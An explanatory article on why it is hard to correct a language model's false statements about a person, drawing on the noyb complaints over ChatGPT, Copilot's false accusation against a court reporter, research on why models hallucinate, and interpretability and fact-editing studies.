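# Why it is hard to correct a language model's false statement about one person

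## What correcting a statement means for a database and for a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on such models. They write fluently about real people, but some of what they write is false, such as a wrong employer, a wrong age, or sometimes a crime that never happened. A person who finds an error in a bank's files can ask for a correction, and a clerk can make it. It is just as easy to ask the company behind a language model for a correction, but the company usually has no field in which to enter the right answer.

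noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, put this problem before a regulator on 29 April 2024. Its complaint to the Austrian data protection authority concerned a date of birth. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date for a public figure instead of telling users that it lacked the information. The man asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused. Correction was not possible, the company replied, and a block on questions about him would hide everything else about him as well. Nor did it disclose which data had led to the wrong date. noyb argued that this broke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The complaint left the man unnamed, but he was Max Schrems, the Austrian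 lawyer who founded noyb, as Schrems himself confirmed to the journalist David Meyer for *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’* (2024).

The case has moved slowly. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to settle the matter between the two sides in May 2024. In September 2024 it concluded that the case did not fall to Austria alone, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator, because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. Noyb's list of AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing. There is also little precedent for the case. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a fine of 15 million euros that the Italian authority had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to the Cross-Border Data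 Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), that was the only such fine in Europe.

OpenAI's position has since changed. Four Canadian privacy regulators jointly investigated ChatGPT and published their findings in May 2026. OpenAI told them that it can now keep a single detail about a public figure out of ChatGPT's answers and leave the rest, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The refusal that Schrems received is therefore partly out of date. But this method only blocks a date from appearing and does not correct whatever produced it. In its *Europe privacy policy*, as updated in August 2026, OpenAI commits only to considering correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

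### Correcting a record

To correct a date of birth in a database, a clerk looks the person up by name or customer number and types the right date over the wrong one in the date field. The system logs who made the change, when, and what the old date was. From then on, every letter or screen that uses that field shows the new date. Real offices also keep copies and backups, and an old date can survive in one of them for years. But each copy is also a record in a known place, so someone who looks for it can find it.

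Eight days after noyb filed its complaint, OpenAI drew this contrast itself in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), where a heading calls its models "learning machines, not databases". OpenAI has only a limited ability to search its training text for passages about a given person and find where an error came from. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) gives the company's explanation, which came in response to an unrelated complaint that reached Ireland through the Dutch authority. OpenAI explained that its training data are unstructured. It does not link pieces of text to particular people and has no index, like a search engine's, for finding everything about someone. It can search for an exact identifier such as an email address. It did this for the complainant and found nothing, but such a search misses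 every passage that mentions the person in some other way.

All of that concerns the training text. The model is one step further from any record, because of how it produces a sentence.

### How a model arrives at a date

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into numbers. A date such as "14 March 1985" becomes several tokens.

The model consists of often many billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that applies them. The code combines the weights with the tokens of the text so far in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

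Training sets the model's weights. At first, the model's predictions are close to random. The training program gives it real text and has it predict the next word, as in the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. The program compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the weights very slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. No one enters a fact at any point. If thousands of web pages give the same date of birth for a film star, thousands of small shifts make that date probable after the star's name. If hardly any page gives a person's date of birth, the model still assigns probabilities to dates, because a sentence that begins "He was born on" nearly always continues with one.

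A second, much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, then uses sample conversations and material from human trainers to turn a predictor of web text into a program that answers questions. OpenAI also trains its models to decline some requests, including requests for private information about people.

The finished model has no access to the text it was trained on, and OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of it. OpenAI adds that the model can occasionally reproduce a passage more or less word for word if the passage appears on a great many websites. This happens because the model's weights make that sequence of words very probable, not because a file inside the model holds the passage. The model uses the same weights for everything else it writes.

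A language model produces an answer one token at a time. Suppose someone asks for a woman's birthday and the reply so far reads "Her birthday is". To use invented figures, the model might assign 9 per cent to "14", 8 per cent to "3", 7 per cent to "21", and smaller shares to the other days. The program then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability. This is called sampling. If it picks "14", it adds that to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text to get the month. If "March" now gets 20 per cent, the chance of the full answer "14 March" is 0.09 × 0.20, or a little under 2 per cent. Another run might pick "3" and then a different month. For the film star, one date has almost all the probability, so nearly every run gives the same date.

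*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Nachum and colleagues, describes asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three tries with one model are only an anecdote, but they show a problem that a request for correction can run into. A clerk correcting a database needs to be told which entry is wrong, whereas the model had produced three wrong dates and might well have produced another on a fourth attempt.

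### Four places to intervene

ChatGPT is a system built around a language model. The system puts the developer's standing instructions before the user's question, and may also run a web search and add what it finds. The model receives all this as one long text and continues it. A separate program, called an output filter, can then block or change the result before the user sees it. To stop the system from giving a false date of birth, a developer can therefore work on four things: the training data, the weights, the documents supplied with the question, and the output. In the Canadian inquiry, OpenAI had to tell the regulators what it does, or cannot do, at each of these points.

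Training data is the earliest point at which a developer can intervene, but changes to it take the longest to have any effect because they affect only future models. OpenAI told the regulators that it now runs a tool over its training text that detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal information. This reduces what a future model can reveal about private people, but its use in correcting a wrong date of birth is less clear. Deleting every page with the wrong date does not teach the model the right one, and deleting the pages with the right date as well leaves the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays that are missing from the training data as their example of facts on which a model is bound to make errors after its first round of training. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one, and nothing in the rest of the text helps the model identify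 the right one.

Ideally, one would correct the weights, because they produce the date. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that "untraining" a model, so that it no longer uses or generates particular information about a person, is not currently feasible. It said that training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly and leaves no stored copy to remove. OpenAI was describing its own product to regulators who wanted it to do more, so it is better to check its claim against research on altering trained models.

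Supplying documents with a question changes the model's input but not its weights. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI can make the model more likely to search the web for questions about that person and use current pages in its answers. If the search finds a page with the right date, the user will probably get the right date. Without a search, the answer still comes from the weights. The developer's instructions work the same way, because they are also text supplied with the question.

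Finally, OpenAI filters the output using what it calls a blocklist. If it cannot correct an error for technical reasons and has verified that the information belongs to the person who complained, it adds the information to the list, and ChatGPT's answers no longer contain it. The newer tool that withholds one detail about a public figure also acts on the output.

### Three tests of a correction

Each of these measures does something about the wrong date, and the database gives a standard for judging whether it amounts to a correction. When the clerk changed the field, the old date disappeared from everything that used that field, the rest of the record stayed the same, and the new date remained until somebody changed it again. A correction to a language model can fall short in any of these three respects.

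A correction is complete if the false claim no longer appears in any wording, language or context. For Schrems's date of birth, a correct answer to "When was Max Schrems born?" is not enough. The same error can appear when someone asks how old he is, asks in German, requests a short biography, or has the model put a dozen privacy campaigners in order of age. In a database, all of these would draw on one field. For a model, each is a different text with its own probabilities, and an improvement in one may not carry over to the others. Where a model produces several wrong dates, as it did with Kalai, the correction has to remove all 364 wrong dates, not just the one in the complaint. The right date would meet this standard, and so would a reply that the date is not available, which noyb faulted ChatGPT for not giving.

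Sampling also makes a correction hard to confirm. If the wrong date still appears in one answer out of fifty, a person who asks twenty times has about a two in three chance of never seeing it (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but nobody would want to use it. A correction should therefore also be selective, meaning that it leaves true statements about the person, and statements about everyone else, unchanged. After a selective correction, ChatGPT would still describe Schrems as an Austrian lawyer, the founder of noyb and a long-standing opponent of Meta in the courts. It would also give other people's birthdays as well or as badly as before, including those of any namesakes (people with the same or nearly the same name). The block that OpenAI described to him in 2024 might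 have been complete, but it would plainly not have been selective.

The third test is whether a correction lasts through model updates, new versions and changes in the documents that the system reads. OpenAI trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so an adjustment to the weights of one generation does not pass to the next. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on either. If OpenAI had found a way in the spring of 2024 to correct Schrems's date in the weights of those two models, the correction would have been lost when they were retired, with the complaint still pending in Ireland. A newer model may or may not repeat the error, and the only way to find out is to ask it more than once.

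Blocklists and web searches both work outside the model's weights. A blocklist can stay in force when the model changes, provided that the company carries it over to the new system. An answer based on a web search stays correct as long as the search keeps finding pages with the right date, but the owners of those pages can change them or take them down.

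## How false statements about a person arise

Which of these measures can help depends on how the false statement arose. People usually use the word "hallucination" for any false output, whichever of at least three causes produced it. A model can repeat an error from its training text. It can attach to one person facts that belong to another person or event (conflation). It can also use general patterns in the text to compose a statement that no source contains (fabrication).

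### Repeated errors

Training on a false statement makes a model more likely to produce it, just as training on a true one does. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and cite studies in which models reproduced errors from their training text. They add that fine-tuning reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It probably helps less with errors about private individuals, because a developer can anticipate a popular myth and train against it, but can't anticipate a wrong date of birth on a sports club's old website.

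Schrems's wrong date may have come from a page with the same error, but OpenAI did not disclose the source. Errors about one person that a model repeats from its training text are generally hard to document, because someone would have to find the false page and show that it was in that text.

If someone finds the page, the site's owner can correct it. The correction helps systems that search the web now and models that train on a later copy of the page.

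### Conflation: Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reported from the courts for years. In August 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it presented the articles on his culture blog. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot replied that he had been convicted of child abuse, had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and, as a mortician, had exploited grieving women. The real perpetrators were defendants in cases that Bernklau had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

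Copilot falsely linked the court reporter Martin Bernklau to child abuse, an error that Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes to the statistics of his many bylines. In a court report, the journalist's name appears a few lines above the description of the crime. German newspapers often shorten or omit the defendant's name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A model trained on many such pages may give words about child abuse a high probability after "Martin Bernklau", even though every page was accurate. Copilot can also search the web, so the error may have arisen partly when it processed the articles it fetched.

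Judges and lawyers run the same risk, according to heise online, because their names also appear next to other people's crimes. People with namesakes also run this risk. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested which names language models recognise. They had to add a role, an employer and a field to each name, as in "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT", and they counted a fluent biography of the wrong person as a failure.

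Conflation is harder to correct than a repeated error because there is no false page to take down. Removing Bernklau's court reports from the training text would also remove the true record of his career. A selective correction would have to keep the link between him and the trials and change only his role in them. It would also have to cover every trial he reported on, since each could lead to another false accusation. Microsoft tried to remove the false entries, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau*, they reportedly came back.

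### Fabrication: Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes part of the reply, which described a father whose two young sons had died in a pond near their home in December 2020. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) reports that the reply also said Holmen had murdered both boys, tried to kill a third son and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the reply had his home town and number of sons right. Holmen told the BBC that the age gap was roughly right too.

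The home town probably came from a page that mentioned his name together with Trondheim. The number of sons and the age gap could be lucky guesses. Much of the rest seems to follow general patterns. For example, 21 years is the ordinary maximum prison sentence in Norway, so a model is likely to give that figure when writing about a Norwegian murder conviction. Parts of the story may still have come from reports of a real crime, which would make it partly a conflation. An outsider cannot rule this out without access to the training text.

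noyb filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It asked that OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about him, and pay a fine. noyb (2025) also argued that OpenAI's Irish office, which opened in September 2023, was probably a formality and did not control the model. The case went to Ireland all the same. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Irish Data Protection Commission was handling it. OpenAI's answer, according to the BBC, is that the case concerns an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has updated its models since.

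Noyb's two technical requests, to delete the false story and to make results about Holmen accurate, are difficult to apply to a fabrication. The model has no stored sentence to delete. A filter can block this particular story, but the model would still lack information about Holmen and may generate a different story in another run. To produce accurate results about a private man, the system would need more personal data about him, which is an odd outcome for a privacy complaint. The simplest correct answer would be that ChatGPT has no reliable information about him.

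### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first round of training creates a model's tendency to invent answers, and that the tests developers later use to compare models preserve it. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

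For the first stage, they show that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used as a true-or-false classifier by labeling a statement true if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would make a good classifier. So where no good classifier is possible, the model must generate falsehoods, at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays are hard to classify because, unlike spelling, they don't follow patterns that a classifier can learn.

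How often this matters depends on how many facts the training text lacks. Kalai and colleagues estimate that with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. About one in five of the next sightings should then be of a new species. In the same way, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, roughly 20 per cent of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text does not give. Kalai and colleagues call such one-off facts singletons and prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

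error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in real text.

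If a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays and 20 million of them are singletons, s is 0.20. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A well-calibrated model will therefore get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20 per cent. With only a million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8 per cent, so the result gives a high minimum only for large collections of facts.

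A model may reproduce many of the singletons correctly. They serve only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training data, and the errors arise on those missing birthdays. The bound is an average over many questions, so it cannot be used to predict whether a model will get the details of Holmen or any other individual wrong.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, the right answers follow no pattern, each answer can be written in only one way, and the questions come from the same mix as the training examples. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when those assumptions don't hold. The assumption that answers follow no pattern makes the task harder, because facts about people often do follow patterns. A man from Trondheim is more likely to speak Norwegian than Portuguese, and a model can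 use that to guess better than chance, but also to make a false biography more convincing.

The assumption about calibration has drawn the most attention. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier form of the bound. The first round of training pushes δ towards zero, but fine-tuning can raise it again. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for models that have had no fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model can learn to reply "I don't know". Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. They used two of the earlier assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that produces statements from outside its training text will very probably produce false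 ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone does not fix this. The solution is for the model to add nothing new, for example by declining to answer.

Experiments fit the theory fairly well. Miao and Kearns ran simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that errors rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its errors. But the share of singletons does not explain every error. Book and article references usually appear in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Nor does the bound explain why a model would make up a murder about Holmen rather than something harmless, such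 as a different job.

If models can learn to reply "I don't know", why do they often guess instead? In the second part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. When admitting uncertainty earns nothing, a guess can only help a model's score. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

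### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Language models have little information about most people, including Holmen. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other subjects, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. About one model in eight could give a specific, correct fact about a typical gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The share was 40 per cent for working researchers and 100 per cent for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It is presumably close to zero for a private citizen. To decline when it lacks information about someone, a model needs some internal signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

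Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. They found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

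To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's activity, a technique called steering. When they added the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

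In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model refuses to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. A false answer can arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no matching facts. Holmen's case would fit this explanation if his name and town appeared together somewhere in the training text, but nobody has published such an analysis of the model that produced the answer.

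Newer work casts doubt on how much of this the features explain. Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a signal about twice as strong as all its normal activity at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and got the same strong effect. They then took matched pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name, and copied the feature's ordinary value from one to the other. This produced only a small fraction of the normal difference in refusals. The same kind of test did detect an effect for a different feature, which governs refusals of instructions, so the method can find effects. Che and Li conclude that steering a behaviour with a feature does not show that the model normally uses that feature for it. The "unknown" feature can force a refusal, but a model's ordinary decision to decline probably depends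 on much else.

Even a perfect signal for familiar names would not detect every false statement. Bernklau's name was presumably familiar to the model, but the model made the wrong connections to it. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that false answers built on a real association with the subject involve much the same internal steps as true answers, while false answers detached from the subject look different inside the model and are easier to detect. They concluded that a model's internal activity reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether that thing is true. Ferrando and colleagues did find a separate feature that predicts wrong answers, but it scored 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

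A developer might therefore, in principle, make a model decline to answer more readily when a name is barely familiar. That could prevent fabrications like the one about Holmen. It would do little for Bernklau unless the model declined to discuss him at all, which would also withhold accurate information about his career.

### What asking again can reveal

A person who finds a false statement usually cannot look inside the model, but can ask the question again, and the answers give some indication of the cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with an example in which a model gives different wrong answers for Kalai's birthday. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such variation as typical when a model lacks enough knowledge. If a model picked at random among 365 equally likely dates, two answers would match only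 once in 365 attempts on average. An error repeated many times in the training text should instead come back nearly unchanged.

Kalai and colleagues had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice, compare their own two answers, and decline to answer if the two disagreed. GPT-5's right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Its wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 44 to 14 per cent. Most of its errors were therefore unstable, but about a third remained. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell from 30 to 20 per cent, so about two thirds remained.

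An answer that stays the same across repeated runs may still be false, and its stability does not identify the cause. The model may have learned it from a page containing the error, or may be confusing two people. The answer may also be a guess in which one option is much more probable than the others. If one wrong date has a probability of one half, two runs will both give it a quarter of the time. Some systems always choose the most probable token, so even a pure guess will be the same every time.

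Variation in the answers is not conclusive either. Copilot could have accused Bernklau of a different crime each time and still have taken them all from his articles. Conflation is the likelier explanation if each version matches a real event with some link to the person, and fabrication is likelier if no one can find a match for the details. These checks work best in a new conversation with web search turned off, since otherwise the answers may reflect earlier messages or search results. They also require access to the same model, which Holmen can no longer be sure he has, because OpenAI has changed its models since the answer about him appeared.

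## Why the weights cannot be searched for a claim

An outsider can only question a model, but its developer also has the weights. OpenAI could search for Holmen's name in the file of weights that produced the story about him. It would find nothing, because the file contains only numbers. A cleverer search might find the story, depending on what makes the weights opaque, and people use "opaque" for three separate problems.

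One problem is that OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so Holmen cannot examine them or hire someone to do it. This is a business decision. Google and Meta, for example, let anyone download the weights of their Gemma and Llama models.

Each weight is an unlabeled number, such as 0.0173, and nobody can tell by looking at it what it contributes to an answer. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do, has made some progress on this problem.

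The deeper problem is that a model does not store each fact in a separate part of its weights. The weights that make "14 March" probable after one name also affect what the model writes about other people and other dates. A telephone directory in an unknown script still has one line per person, so someone who deciphered the script could find the right line. Even a developer with full access to a model's weights has no such line to find.

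### Superposition

A language model calculates in layers, usually dozens, and each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Most neurons in language models respond to more than one kind of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and proper names. If one neuron were active only for Max Schrems and another only for dates of birth, a developer could look for the connection between the two.

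Elhage, Hume and colleagues explained in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) how one neuron can take part in many features. Features are directions, and a direction can run across many neurons at once. Two features are fully independent only if their directions are at right angles. A model with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The model can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it means that each neuron is shared by many features.

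To show the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active in most inputs, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four. At 90 per cent it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also makes each of its neighbours look about 31 per cent active (cos 72° ≈ 0.31). The network can filter out these faint signals as long as neighbouring features are seldom active together.

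*From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. A private citizen's name is a very rare feature. Hardly any text mentions both Holmen and some other private person, so an overlap between the two barely increases the model's training loss. The overlap becomes a problem only when someone wants to change what the model writes about one of them without changing what it writes about the other.

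### Layers that work like a memory

About two thirds of a typical language model's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read such a layer as a set of pairs. Each pair has a key, which detects a pattern in the text so far, and a value, which makes certain next tokens more probable. Leaving out a constant, the layer computes

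output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … 

Here x is the input, k₁ and v₁ are the first key and its value, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The better the input matches a key, the more that key's value contributes to the output.

Unlike database keys, which each identify a record, the keys in the experiment responded to patterns in text. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, graduate students examined the 25 pieces of text that activated it most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key responded to text about television shows, another to text that ended in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

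One value in the twelfth layer ranked "jail" highest as the next word. The texts that activated its key included a sentence about a player called Grady, who received twenty days, but only 2 of the 50 texts that activated the key most strongly continued with "jail". Deleting this key and its value would also disturb the other 48, and might not remove the sentence about Grady, because many pairs contribute to each prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 pairs in each layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single pair. If ChatGPT's "21 years" for Holmen came about in this way, it was the sum of many small contributions, and perhaps none of them ranked "21" highest by itself.

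### Tracing a fact through the model

Nobody can look up a fact in a model's weights, so researchers have tried to locate facts by damaging the model's calculation and repairing it piece by piece. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called causal tracing, which runs the same sentence through the model three times.

In the clean run, the model receives a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record all its internal activity. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model loses most of the information about the subject. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one chosen point they put back the activity recorded in the clean run and let the calculation continue. They then compare the probability of the right answer:

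total effect = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, gives figures for this sentence. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one point raised the probability to, say, 0.301, that point's indirect effect would be 0.300, and it would evidently carry much of the information.

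Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's internal state only in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the contribution of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process the end of its name, and they based an editing method called ROME on this.

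Causal tracing provides useful evidence about how recall works, but researchers cannot use it to search the weights for a claim. They must already have the sentence and the answer, and the result describes the model's activity while it processes that sentence, not a set of weights. If a model gave the wrong date for Schrems, tracing might show where in the calculation that date became probable, but it could not list what else the model would write about him.

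Later work also suggests that recall is more complicated. Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information flows during recall, with the subject and the words that name the relation ("is in the city of") feeding into the answer at different points. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add up. If that holds generally, blocking one mechanism may weaken a false statement without removing it.

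Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that matters most for corrections, that a fact should be changed where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and then used ROME to replace each one at various layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME normally changes, but editing those layers still worked. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

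Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, where location might be expected to matter more than in replacing them, and three other kinds of edit. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They used short English sentences and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

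Suppressing a false date of birth by changing one part of a model also doesn't show that the date was stored there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 7 billion weights and 1,024 attention heads, which are small units within the attention layers. An earlier method had picked out 16 heads where truthfulness appeared to be located. Wang and Veitch calculated the best possible change to those heads, and it made the model's answers about as truthful as retraining across all the heads did. Calculating the best change to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads they tried one at a time, 5 were each enough on their own. These results may not carry over exactly to a single fact like a date of birth, because truthfulness is a general tendency.

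### The athletes' sports

At the end of 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda reported on its attempt to work out completely, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls facts. The team deliberately chose a simple case. It studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

In the first part of the work, the team switched off one component after another and narrowed the lookup to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. Given only the tokens of a name, these layers found the right sport 86 per cent of the time. A simple linear measurement of the model's activity after these layers was enough to read off the sport.

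The team could not explain how the five layers got from the name to the sport. One hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise "Michael" and "Jordan" together and produce "basketball" in a single step, but the evidence showed that the layers build on one another's output. Another was that the early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. In that case the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins, but it became gradually more readable from layer to layer. The team gave up after six to seven months of full-time work, unable to assign the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

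Google DeepMind then argued that this failure may come from the task itself. Edges help in recognising many different pictures, so a network that sorts pictures has meaningful intermediate steps for a researcher to find. Recalling facts about people involves few such steps, because knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. A researcher can still describe each neuron as a table of numbers (3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on) and the network's output as the sum of these tables, but the 3 has no meaning apart from that sum. The only full explanation of a pure lookup is therefore the complete list of names and answers. To get the entry for one name, a researcher has to run the network on that name, which is what a user does by asking.

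These results call for some caution because a person's sport is not a pure lookup, since the origin of a name gives hints about it. Birthdays are probably harder, because nothing about a name hints at a birthday. The team also had only 1,500 facts with which to explain 50,000 neurons, and it did not claim that the task was impossible. People who share a name add another difficulty. The team guessed that a model either ignores the less famous person or looks up a mixture of both and sorts it out later from the context.

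### What newer tools can find about one person

Interpretability researchers can study a model without deciphering single neurons. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity. It describes each state of the model as a sum of a few features from a very large set, which undoes part of the superposition. Ferrando and colleagues used such autoencoders to find their features for known and unknown names. Anthropic's circuit tracing goes further and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer and the links between them.

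This is a good reply, because the older methods lacked features with recognisable meanings. The improvement may be modest, though, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the key-value pairs in feed-forward layers are almost as easy to interpret.

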